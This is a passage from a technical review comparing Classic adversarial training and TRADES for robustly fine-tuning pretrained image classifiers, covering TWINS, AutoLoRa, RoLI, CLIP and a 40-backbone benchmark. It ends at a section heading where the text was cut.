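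Liu and colleagues compared three starting points for a ResNet-50, training each with Classic AT at ε = 8/255 and testing with a ten-step PGD attack:

| Starting weights | Caltech, clean / robust (%) | CUB, clean / robust (%) | Dogs, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Non-robust | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

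On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, randomly initialised networks did far worse than pretrained ones despite training for twice as many epochs, so even a non-robust backbone is valuable. Liu and colleagues concluded that robust pretraining is indispensable to robustness on the new task. Results with the ε schedule have since weakened that claim, although the schedule doesn't fully match a robust backbone.

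For TRADES, the nearest evidence comes from Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*. Their baseline is TRADES with a cross-entropy attack and the settings of Liu and colleagues, who fixed β at 6. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 backbones that had been pretrained against attacks of different sizes, always using 8/255 for fine-tuning and testing:

| Limit in pretraining | CIFAR-100, clean / robust (%) | DTD, clean / robust (%) |
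|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-robust) | 30.62 / 13.33 | 23.94 / 7.23 |
| 1/255 | 55.37 / 26.33 | 47.13 / 23.62 |
| 4/255 | 58.55 / 30.08 | 47.86 / 23.49 |

DTD is a small set of texture photographs. Pretraining against attacks of size 1/255, an eighth of the size used later, gave most of the benefit. TRADES evidently still did poorly with a non-robust backbone, despite the gentle start that the formulas predict.

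The CIFAR-100 result is somewhat suspect because the TRADES baseline used a learning rate of 0.001, chosen for a robust backbone, while TWINS and AutoLoRa started at 0.01 and reached 57.16% and 56.36% clean accuracy from the same non-robust weights. The DTD result is harder to attribute to the learning rate, because the TRADES baseline had the higher rate there and all three methods still ended between 24% and 27% clean accuracy. The experiment shows that TRADES can perform badly with a non-robust backbone, but it didn't include Classic AT, so we can't tell which loss performs better in that setting.

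If the backbone is robust, attacks reverse fewer of its features, and both losses can use the rest from the start. The difference between Classic AT and TRADES early in fine-tuning should then be smaller, and a ranking found on robust backbones may not hold on the non-robust ones that most people have.

### Features worth preserving

Unlike a randomly initialized network, a pretrained backbone starts with useful features, and robust fine-tuning can make them worse for clean images. Liu and colleagues froze the weights of their robust ResNet-50 and trained only the head against attacks, letting the batch norm statistics adapt. On Caltech, this gave 78.97% clean accuracy, about three points more than updating all the weights with Classic AT, but robust accuracy was much lower (36.17% against 48.37%). On CIFAR-10, whose small images look less like the pretraining data, freezing the weights lowered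 both clean accuracy (79.48% against 89.77%) and robust accuracy (12.46% against 52.24%).

The backbone has to change to become robust on the new task, but some of the change is harmful. To limit the harm, Liu and colleagues tried adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the pretrained features. They also tried training on pretraining images alongside the new ones. On CIFAR-10, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy. On Caltech, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. They attribute this to both methods keeping the network too close to its old task.

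TRADES has no term that refers to the pretrained weights either. Its clean term favors features that classify clean images well, as pretrained features already do, so TRADES might preserve more of them than Classic AT does. But at high β the divergence term can pull the model away from correct clean predictions. Whether TRADES preserves the pretrained features therefore depends on β as well as on the form of the loss.

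### Fewer images and fewer updates

CUB has 5,994 training images, or about 30 per class, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, which is about 2,800 updates on CUB with batches of 128. The original TRADES run on CIFAR-10, which stopped at epoch 76, had about 29,700 updates.

With so few updates, a slow start takes up a large share of training. A network that begins to learn at epoch 30 of 50 has 20 epochs left, and a five-epoch run would end before a ten-epoch delay was over. Slow learning also delays when the two losses nearly coincide.

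Robust overfitting seems milder in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell about eight points from its peak when Rice and colleagues trained with Classic AT from random weights. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50, it fell 2.4 points from the best epoch to the last on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100, and between 0.5 and 1.4 on the three other datasets. Ngnawé and colleagues found so little overfitting that they report the final model. Differences in when training stops should therefore distort comparisons less than they did in 2019.

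### TWINS: keeping the pretraining statistics

TWINS is a method for fine-tuning robust backbones that contain batch normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning normalises with the current batch's mean and standard deviation, so the statistics gathered in pretraining soon disappear. Liu and colleagues keep them by running two versions of the network with the same weights. The adaptive version uses the current batch's statistics, and the frozen version uses the stored pretraining statistics. Each version gets half of every batch, and the loss is

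$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frozen}}$$

Only the adaptive version remains after training. Because each version processes half a batch, the method adds almost no computation.

Liu and colleagues see a second benefit in the size of the gradients. If one doubles a weight vector $w$ that feeds an ordinary batch norm layer, the layer's standard deviation doubles too and its output stays the same. It follows that

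$$\|\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}\|=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_{u}\mathcal{L}\|,\qquad u=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Shrinking the weights therefore enlarges the gradient without improving its direction. With frozen statistics, doubling $w$ does change the output, so gradient size no longer depends on weight size in this way. In the TWINS experiments on three datasets, TWINS had clearly larger gradients than Classic AT, with no higher relative variation, and its weights moved away from their starting point faster. The drop from best to final robust accuracy also shrank, for instance from 2.9 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. Resetting the stored statistics to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so the stored values themselves matter.

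Across five datasets, TWINS raised the clean accuracy of Classic AT by an average of 2.18 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.21. For TRADES, the average gains were 1.46 and 0.69 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Over three runs of Classic AT on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.15 points. On Caltech and CUB, TWINS averaged about a point lower than Classic AT in robust accuracy over three runs.

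Both versions of the network in TWINS receive only attacked images with Classic AT, and clean and attacked images with TRADES. Because TWINS doesn't divide clean and attacked images between the versions, it doesn't address how TRADES should normalise them. It also offers less to Swin or ConvNeXt, since layer normalisation has no stored statistics to freeze, though Liu and colleagues expect their argument about gradient size to carry over.

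There is a further complication in what the paper calls TRADES. Its pseudocode takes the cross-entropy on the attacked image, where Zhang and colleagues take it on the clean one:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p',y)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

That is Classic AT with an added consistency penalty. It pushes attacked images towards their labels from the first update, so it has no gentle start. In the example with the reversible feature, a score of ±0.5 gives a loss of about 5.14 at β = 6, well above the 4.605 of a network whose output doesn't depend on the image. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, we can learn little from them about how TRADES proper behaves with an untrained head. Xu and colleagues, who follow the same settings, write the loss with the clean cross-entropy.

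### AutoLoRa: gradients that disagree

Xu and colleagues started from a suspicion about TRADES itself, namely that its two terms pull the shared backbone in different directions. To check, they computed the gradient of each term with respect to the backbone's weights $\theta_1$ and took the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{GS}=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathrm{CE}(p,y),\ \nabla_{\theta_1}\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

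A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Averaged over the training images, the similarity was very low for TRADES on DTD, CIFAR-10 and CUB. It was somewhat higher for TWINS, which was also more robust. Xu and colleagues infer that disagreement between the gradients makes training unstable and limits robustness.

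The measurement is useful, but it doesn't fully support the inference. Gradients at right angles don't interfere with each other, at least for small steps. The cosine also ignores size, so a low value early in training may involve a divergence gradient too small to matter. Some opposition is also unavoidable. At any minimum of the total loss, the average gradient of the clean term and β times that of the divergence must cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. Low similarity late in training may just mean that TRADES has balanced the two terms.

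Classic AT is also subject to this conflict, even though its loss has only one term. That term implicitly contains a clean loss and a sensitivity penalty, and these can conflict within a single gradient without the conflict being measured. Ngnawé and colleagues saw signs of this when ordinary fine-tuning of a non-robust backbone steadily lowered the clean loss while the loss on attacked images rose.

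AutoLoRa separates the two objectives by adding a low-rank branch, a pair of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product has the same shape as the backbone's weights. Clean images pass through weights $\bar\theta_1+BA$, where the bar means that no gradient reaches $\theta_1$. Attacked images pass through $\theta_1$ alone. Writing $\tilde p$ for the branch's prediction on the clean image, the loss is

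$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde p,y)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}(p',y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p')$$

The clean images train the branch and the head, while only the attacked images train the backbone. The branch acts as a teacher whose predictions serve as soft labels. At rank 8, it increases the parameter count by less than 5%, and it isn't needed in the finished model.

The loss weights depend on the branch's clean accuracy $s$ on the training images, with $\lambda_1=1-s$ and $\lambda_2=6s$. With 100 classes and an untrained head, $s$ is about 0.01, so the clean term has a weight of 0.99, the attacked cross-entropy 0.01 and the divergence 0.06. When $s$ reaches 0.8, these weights are 0.2, 0.8 and 4.8. AutoLoRa is therefore designed to learn the clean task first, with attacks barely changing the backbone until the soft labels are accurate enough to learn from. The formulas suggest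 that TRADES with an untrained head does the same unintentionally.

AutoLoRa had higher AutoAttack accuracy than the TRADES baseline in all 12 combinations of two robust ResNets and six datasets, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Its clean accuracy was higher in 11 of them, by up to 5.5 points. Xu and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their PGD accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the results for every method.

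The source of AutoLoRa's gain is less clear, because besides adding the branch, it changes the loss terms, their weights and the learning-rate schedule. Giving TWINS the new schedule didn't improve its robust accuracy on any of four datasets, so the schedule probably isn't the source. But no experiment keeps the new loss and removes the branch. The result also doesn't show that TRADES is better than Classic AT, because AutoLoRa's loss includes the Classic AT loss, which is the cross-entropy between predictions on attacked inputs and the true labels. As $s$ approaches 1, the clean term vanishes, leaving Classic AT plus a divergence penalty of weight 6.

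Someone who uses plain TRADES could first try two simpler changes that need no branch or extra parameters. Detaching the clean prediction in the divergence term removes part of the conflict between the two loss terms, and lowering β reduces it. Neither change would eliminate the conflict, since the clean and attacked images would still train the same backbone.

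## Which loss published fine-tuning studies use

Research groups differ on which loss they treat as the default for robust fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues, who proposed AutoLoRa, call TRADES "vanilla" robust fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues, who proposed the ε schedule, call Classic AT the standard approach and define robust fine-tuning as fine-tuning with that loss. Both groups took their default from earlier work.

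### Eight studies side by side

Fine-tuning studies have differed in their choice of loss since at least 2020. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) used Classic AT to fine-tune classifiers on attacked images for ten epochs, after the classifiers had been trained only on clean images. In *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, Xu, Li and Yang (2020) introduced AMOC, a method for pretraining a network on attacked images without labels, and then fine-tuned the network with TRADES.

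Later studies differ in which loss they use. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with the true label as the target for both, instead of using Classic AT or TRADES. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of updating a pretrained model, all with Classic AT.

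| Study | Backbone and start | Loss | β | ε | Test attack | Stated reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50, non-robust | Classic AT | – | 8/255 on CIFAR, 2/255 on ImageNet | PGD, 20 steps | PGD training is the usual defence |
| Xu, Li and Yang (AMOC) | ResNet-18, robust | TRADES | not given | 8/255 | AutoAttack and others | Follows an earlier method |
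| Hou and colleagues | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, non-robust | Clean plus attacked cross-entropy | – | 2/255 to 8/255 in tests | PGD, 20 steps | Protects clean accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues (TWINS) | ResNet-50, mainly robust | Both | 6 | 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps; AutoAttack | Both are popular baselines |
| Xu and colleagues (AutoLoRa) | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, mainly robust | TRADES as baseline, extended in AutoLoRa | 6 | 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps; AutoAttack | Better generalisation |
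| Hua and colleagues | ViT-B and Swin-B, mainly robust | Classic AT | – | 8/255; some tests at 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps; AutoAttack | None |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | Six backbones, mainly non-robust | Classic AT | – | 4/255 and 8/255 | APGD, 10 steps; some AutoAttack | Standard practice; TRADES is harder to scale |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 40 backbones, both kinds | Both | 1 | 4/255 | AutoAttack | No consensus on the loss |

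The table doesn't cover every study, so the number of rows for each loss doesn't show which is more popular. Xu and colleagues cite six more papers that use this kind of loss to fine-tune self-supervised robust models, while Heuillet and colleagues, in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, name Singh and colleagues (2024) as users of Classic AT.

The rows with TRADES don't all describe the same method. TWINS, AutoLoRa and the 40-backbone benchmark all combine the TRADES weight update with Classic AT's cross-entropy attack, so the fine-tuning results for TRADES come mostly from this hybrid.

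### The reasons that researchers give

Jeddi and colleagues call PGD training the "de facto" defence and argue that a model robust to PGD is robust to every other gradient-based attack. AutoAttack, which came out a few months before their paper, had already shown that this can fail, because its gradient-based attacks often succeed where PGD doesn't. Even if the argument were right, it wouldn't be a reason to choose Classic AT over TRADES, because both use PGD.

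Xu, Li and Yang fine-tuned their AMOC-pretrained models with TRADES, "just like ACL", a competing pretraining method. Using the same loss makes sense when comparing two pretraining methods, because any difference in results must then come from the pretraining. However, their table of fully fine-tuned results compares AMOC with models trained from random weights and doesn't include ACL.

Xu and colleagues say that researchers added the clean term to improve generalisation on the new task, since a network that trains only on attacked images may learn too little about clean ones. This is plausible, but a clean term evidently doesn't guarantee high clean accuracy when the divergence term has six times its weight. Classic AT had higher clean accuracy than TRADES at β = 6 in every matched comparison from random weights.

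Ngnawé and colleagues describe TRADES as "harder to scale" than Classic AT in their discussion of AutoLoRa. As usually implemented, TRADES needs only slightly more computation but considerably more memory. The extra memory is a fair reason to prefer Classic AT for a very large backbone on limited hardware, but it doesn't indicate which loss gives the better model.

Hou and colleagues give the most specific reason for their choice of loss. They wanted robustness without any drop in clean accuracy, for uses such as medical diagnosis, and checked whether TRADES could provide it at very low β. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.7% clean accuracy and their own method reached 93.8%. TRADES reached 92.6% at β = 0.01 and 91.4% at β = 0.05. Under PGD at 2/255, TRADES had 49.4% robust accuracy at β = 0.01 and 53.5% at β = 0.05, while their method had 64.9%.

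Changes other than the loss could have contributed to that unfavorable result for TRADES. Their method also starts from a network pretrained on clean images, uses a new attack that concentrates on the most influential pixels, weakens that attack over time, and trains only on clean images for the last ten epochs. The experiment does support their narrower point that lowering β doesn't fully restore clean accuracy.

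### Both losses on the same robust backbone

TWINS provides the most useful direct comparison among these studies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust ResNet-50 with each loss on five datasets, as baselines for their method of keeping the pretraining statistics. They trained all the weights for 60 epochs at ε = 8/255 and chose the learning rate and weight decay by grid search. Each cell gives Classic AT first and TRADES second, in per cent:

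| Dataset | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 / 87.06 | 52.24 / 54.04 | 48.46 / 50.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 / 62.76 | 28.52 / 32.20 | 23.47 / 26.40 |
| Caltech | 75.90 / 69.70 | 48.37 / 47.28 | 43.85 / 43.39 |
| CUB | 65.74 / 58.92 | 26.60 / 27.87 | 22.82 / 22.21 |
| Dogs | 60.09 / 59.99 | 19.80 / 21.36 | 12.30 / 12.05 |
| Average | 72.20 / 67.69 | 35.11 / 36.55 | 30.18 / 30.87 |

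On CIFAR-10, TRADES gains 1.9 points under AutoAttack and loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy, which is similar to the matched comparisons from random weights. On the three high-resolution datasets, its AutoAttack accuracy is slightly lower, and it also loses six to seven points of clean accuracy on two of them, Caltech and CUB.

These AutoAttack gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 points are too small to show that Classic AT is more robust. Caltech has only about 3,060 test images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.9 points. But TRADES had lower clean accuracy than Classic AT on Caltech and CUB by far more than that, with no measurable gain in robustness.

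TRADES's lead on CIFAR-100 may also be partly luck. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the attack limit used to pretrain the backbone and fine-tuned each version with Classic AT:

| Limit in pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 65.47 | 24.76 |
| 2/255 | 67.08 | 25.79 |
| 4/255 | 69.48 | 23.47 |
| 8/255 | 69.93 | 27.71 |

The comparison with TRADES used the 4/255 backbone, which has the lowest robust accuracy of the four. There is no obvious reason for robustness to dip at 4/255 and recover at 8/255, so the Classic AT result at 4/255 may come from an unusually bad run. If its true robust accuracy lay between those of the neighbouring backbones, most of TRADES's 2.9-point lead would disappear.

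Weight decay also affects the results. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of Classic AT ranged from 44.67% to 48.46% across four weight decay values, a spread twice as large as TRADES's lead on that dataset. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a point, so tuning on clean accuracy alone would have missed the effect, as in training from random weights.

The choice of test attack also changes the ranking. Under PGD, TRADES leads by 1.3 points on CUB and 1.6 on Dogs, but under AutoAttack it leads on neither. In the matched CIFAR-10 comparisons from random weights, switching to AutoAttack mostly lowered Classic AT's accuracy more than TRADES's. A fine-tuning study that reports only PGD accuracy could therefore favour either loss, and the earlier work isn't enough to predict which.

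The results are similar when TWINS is combined with each loss. With TRADES, it averages 5.2 points lower clean accuracy than with Classic AT, and only 0.2 points higher AutoAttack accuracy. The TRADES version is again ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and behind on Caltech and Dogs, but this time it is slightly ahead on CUB.

There are two reasons to be cautious about judging TRADES by these results. First, the pseudocode computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image instead of the clean one, which would remove the term that protects clean accuracy. Second, β stayed at 6, a value that comes from work on CIFAR-10. In the table, TRADES does well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images, and badly on the datasets with far fewer. A lower β might have recovered several points of clean accuracy on those smaller datasets while losing little robustness.

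### A smaller comparison on CIFAR-10

Hou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with each loss, using PGD attacks with a small limit of 2.55/255, and tested the results with PGD at three sizes:

| Loss | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 5/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic AT | 88.8 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 11.0 |
| TRADES | 87.9 | 65.0 | 34.3 | 12.1 |

TRADES scored about a point lower than classic adversarial training on clean images and under the weakest attack, but higher under attacks larger than the ones used in training. When the study's own attack replaced PGD during training, TRADES led at all three attack sizes, by 7.5 points at 5/255, and trailed by 2.2 points on clean images.

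So the ranking can depend on whether the test attack is larger than the training attack, which a test at a single ε can't show. But this is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because Hou and colleagues don't say whether these networks started from pretrained weights, what β they used or how much the results vary between runs, and they didn't test with AutoAttack.

AutoLoRa adds no comparison of this kind, because Xu and colleagues didn't use plain Classic AT as a baseline.

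### When a method's gain includes a change of loss

Comparing AutoLoRa with TWINS shows how easily the choice of loss can distort the apparent value of a method. Hua and colleagues list both in their main results, copying the figures from the original papers. For TWINS, they use the version with Classic AT. The table below adds the version with TRADES, along with two of their own results, and averages all of them over the same five datasets:

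| Method | Backbone | Loss | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWINS | ResNet-50 | Classic AT | 74.38 | 36.41 |
| TWINS | ResNet-50 | TRADES | 69.15 | 36.81 |
| AutoLoRa | ResNet-50 | Extended TRADES | 69.62 | 39.32 |
| Full fine-tuning, random head | Swin-B | Classic AT | 76.28 | 40.04 |
| Full fine-tuning, robust head | Swin-B | Classic AT | 84.01 | 46.25 |

AutoLoRa's clean accuracy is 4.8 points lower than that of the Classic AT version of TWINS, and its robust accuracy is 2.9 points higher. Against the TRADES version, AutoLoRa is 0.5 points better on clean images and 2.5 points better under attack. The drop in clean accuracy in the first comparison thus comes from the choice of loss function, and there is no sign that the low-rank branch hurts clean accuracy. Some of the remaining gain under attack may come from choosing checkpoints on the test images.

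AutoLoRa and the best Swin result differ in even more ways. AutoLoRa uses a ResNet-50 backbone and a version of TRADES, while the Swin result uses Classic AT and a Swin-B backbone, which has about three times as many parameters. The Swin model's head also starts from better weights, obtained with robust linear initialisation (RoLI), the method Hua and colleagues propose. They first freeze the robust backbone and train only the head on attacked images, then fine-tune the whole network.

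RoLI beats AutoLoRa by 14.4 points in clean accuracy and 6.9 points in robust accuracy. Swin-B with a randomly initialized head already beats AutoLoRa by 6.7 and 0.7 points, so almost half the gain in clean accuracy does not come from RoLI. These figures don't show how much of that part comes from the backbone and how much from the loss.

Hua and colleagues compared RoLI with a random head on the same Swin-B with the same loss. RoLI improved clean accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and robust accuracy by 6.2, but most of that came from one dataset, Dogs, where the gains were 25.7 and 20.8 points. On the other four datasets, they averaged 3.2 and 2.6. Dogs takes its images from ImageNet, which the backbone had already been trained on. Training only the head on Dogs reached 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy, and full fine-tuning with RoLI reached 91.55% and 45.57%. Most of RoLI's gain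 on Dogs therefore comes from preserving a backbone that was already good.

RoLI also requires two rounds of training against attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that, in tests on Dogs, replacing PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method in the first round made no significant difference to robustness. In the second round, PGD gave slightly better robustness but required more computation. A RoLI result can therefore differ from a plain fine-tuning result in the attack and the amount of computation used, as well as in the head.

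The AMOC results include an extra baseline that largely separates the effect of the method from the effect of its loss. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned AMOC model has 48.75% AutoAttack accuracy, 7.2 points above a ResNet-18 trained from random weights with Classic AT. Xu, Li and Yang also trained a network from random weights with TRADES, which reached 47.07%. Pretraining therefore adds 1.7 of the 7.2 points, and the rest is the difference between the two baselines. On CIFAR-100, pretraining adds 2.4 of the 5.3 points.

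They point this out, noting that AMOC beats TRADES by about 1.5 points with the same loss. The 5.5-point difference between their two baselines on CIFAR-10 probably isn't all due to the loss either, because they used each method's original settings, which the corrections to the 2019 results showed favour TRADES.

Differences in pretraining can have just as large an effect. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with the same loss and schedule, and tested them with PGD at 2/255. The ordinary model reached 69.5% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy. The other, which was also pretrained on a collection of a billion weakly labeled images, reached 74.5% and 50.5%. The 7.5-point difference in robust accuracy is larger than any gap between Classic AT and TRADES in the TWINS comparison, so results from two fine-tuning papers that use different pretrained weights are almost no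 help in comparing their losses.

Comparison with an old baseline can exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning even when the loss stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues report 51.7% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, against 45.84% for Classic AT from random weights. That baseline is the original model of Mądry and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' retuned Classic AT baseline reached 54.52%, though on a somewhat larger network. Fine-tuning still took much less time, with ten epochs taking 486 minutes, compared with 5,418 minutes for the full adversarial run.

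### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and it can classify an image by finding the class name whose text features are most similar to the image's features. For robust fine-tuning, some researchers attach a new head to the image encoder, as with any other backbone. Others use the text encoder instead of a head, so that the model can still recognise classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

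Hua and colleagues tested CLIP with a new head. They fine-tuned three versions of the ViT-B architecture with Classic AT at 8/255 and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, clean / robust (%) | Caltech, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, non-robust | 78.53 / 45.26 | 37.16 / 5.29 |
| ImageNet, non-robust | 87.91 / 50.45 | 52.82 / 25.91 |
| ImageNet, robust | 89.32 / 51.62 | 71.01 / 36.68 |

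CLIP's much larger pretraining set didn't make up for its lack of robust pretraining, and CLIP did worse than even ordinary ImageNet pretraining. But this result is for Classic AT at a fixed ε and may not hold for other ways of training. At 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues raised a CLIP ViT on Caltech from 31.91% clean and 15.49% robust accuracy to 74.83% and 46.64% by phasing in the attack alone. CLIP was far behind an ordinary ViT with a fixed ε, but with the schedule it was about four points behind on clean images and five points ahead under attack.

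Studies that use a text encoder in place of a classification head also differ in whether the training target is a label or a prediction. TeCoA trains on attacked images with their labels, much as Classic AT does, and uses the text features of the class names as the head. FARE and PMG-AFT keep the model's outputs on attacked images close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. This resembles the divergence term in TRADES, except that the target doesn't change during training.

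A frozen-target penalty in the style of TRADES would be $\mathrm{KL}(p^0\,\|\,p')$, where $p^0$ is the frozen model's prediction on the clean image. Its gradient with respect to the attacked scores is $p'-p^0$, compared with $p'-p$ in TRADES. The two gradients are equal at the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, and begin to differ as the model changes.

Suppose the original prediction on a clean image is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an attack changes it to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Under TRADES, the model can remove the penalty by moving both predictions to (0.55, 0.35, 0.1), which makes it less sure of the right answer. A frozen target stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so an attacked prediction of (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) still has a penalty of 0.057, and the model can't reduce it by becoming less certain about clean images.

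The frozen target also directly protects behaviour on clean images. The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case penalty is small only if the clean prediction also stays close to the original. In TRADES, a model that gives the same answer to every image would minimise the divergence term, so the loss also needs the clean cross-entropy.

With a frozen target, the model inherits the original's mistakes. If CLIP confidently mislabels an image, the frozen target trains the model to repeat that mistake under attack, whereas the target in TRADES can improve as the clean term corrects the prediction. Freezing also requires an original model whose outputs are worth keeping. CLIP's are from the start, but a backbone with an untrained head would first need ordinary fine-tuning to produce a usable target.

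## The benchmark of 40 pretrained backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares Classic AT and TRADES on the same backbones, datasets and tests, changing only the loss, and does so on a far larger scale than any other fine-tuning study. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES had the higher total accuracy on 34 of the 40 backbones. The lead is large, but part of it probably comes from Classic AT runs that failed to train properly, and the published totals combine clean and robust accuracy.

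Heuillet and colleagues released the benchmark in August 2025 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. No independent group appears to have repeated it. The closest follow-up is a study of ε schedules by Ngnawé and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026. It shares several authors with the benchmark and reuses some of its data splits, but it trains only with Classic AT, so it can't be used to check the benchmark's comparison of losses.

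### What the benchmark trained and tested

The 40 backbones have between 5 and 90 million parameters and include convolutional networks, transformers, and hybrids of the two. Five of the 40 had robust pretraining. Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned each backbone with both losses under three protocols: all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, and only the head for 50 epochs. Repeating this on six small datasets gave 1,440 fine-tuned models.

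| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Validation images used in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 102 | 255 |
| Land Use (satellite photographs) | 1,428 | 21 | 63 |
| Pets | 3,128 | 37 | 138 |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 100 | about 830 |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 5,899 | 101 | about 260 |
| Cars | 6,922 | 196 | about 305 |

Training always used $\ell_\infty$ attacks at ε = 4/255. The tests covered five types of input: clean images, images with ordinary corruptions, and images attacked under the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms. There were twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, all applied at the middle of a five-level severity scale. Each test used 1,000 images, except on Land Use, which has only 420.

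Only one of the five input types matches the attack used in training. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well a model performs across a range of conditions, which its authors call robust generalisation. It provides less direct evidence about robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255 alone.

### The sum score and the Borda score

Six datasets and five input types give 30 accuracies for each combination of backbone, loss and protocol. The sum score is the total of these accuracies, each expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 30. Dividing the score by 30 gives the mean accuracy.

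The Borda score instead ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and loss trained under the same protocol, separately for each of the 30 tests. A combination earns 80 minus its rank, so first place earns 79 points and last place earns none. The maximum over all 30 tests is therefore 2,370.

The two scores can disagree because the Borda score depends only on the order of the models, not on the differences in accuracy between them. If ten models have almost the same accuracy, an extra half a percentage point can move a model up ten ranks, while beating a single rival by 30 points moves it up only one.

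The Borda score can also place a useless model above a good one. Among the models with only a trained head, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES has a sum score of 0.54. Random guessing would score about 0.55, which is one divided by the number of classes, added up over all 30 tests. This model still ranks tenth of 80 by Borda score, just ahead of a Swin-Base with a sum score of 8.00. This is probably because many accurate models with frozen backbones fall to zero accuracy under attack. A model that gives every image the same answer still gets about one in a hundred right, so it outranks them on the attacked images.

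After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the lowest sum score is 2.74, so no backbone failed everywhere. But a model that failed on one dataset could have gained ranks this way, so the sum score is the safer guide to the size of a difference.

### TRADES leads on most backbones

The best model is ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes (ImageNet-22k). It scores 19.79 with TRADES (a mean accuracy of 66%) and 15.99 with Classic AT (53%).

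Both figures come from the 50-epoch protocol, which gave by far the best results. The highest sum score is only 7.73 after five epochs and 9.13 with a frozen backbone. (Heuillet and colleagues describe 19.79 as 61% and 53% higher than these scores. Those percentages are roughly how far the other two fall below it; 19.79 is more than twice either one.)

Heuillet and colleagues conclude from the mean Borda scores that TRADES is better overall. Comparing the two losses on the same backbone is more informative, because the backbones differ so much in quality. Their ranking table for the 50-epoch protocol lists every combination, so the pairs can be counted:

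| Measure | TRADES higher | Classic AT higher |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 31 backbones | 9 backbones |
| Sum score | 34 backbones | 6 backbones |

The scores rank the two losses differently on five backbones, and on each of these the losses' sum scores differ by less than 1, which is equivalent to about three points of mean accuracy.

Averaged over all 40 backbones, the sum score is 12.6 with TRADES and 10.1 with Classic AT, which correspond to mean accuracies of 42.1% and 33.6%. TRADES therefore leads by 8.5 percentage points on average, and its median lead is 6.6 points. The ten models with the highest Borda scores were all fine-tuned with TRADES. The highest sum score for Classic AT is 16.77, from a Swin-Base whose mean accuracy is ten points below that of the best TRADES model.

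If the two losses were equally good and the backbones were independent, a split as uneven as 31 to 9 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The backbones aren't independent, though. Eleven are versions of ConvNeXt, and TRADES leads on all eleven by both scores. Without them, TRADES leads on 20 of the remaining 29 by Borda score and 23 by sum score. This still favours TRADES, but less strongly than the full count does, and the size of the lead depends on the type of backbone.

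### Some Classic AT runs probably failed

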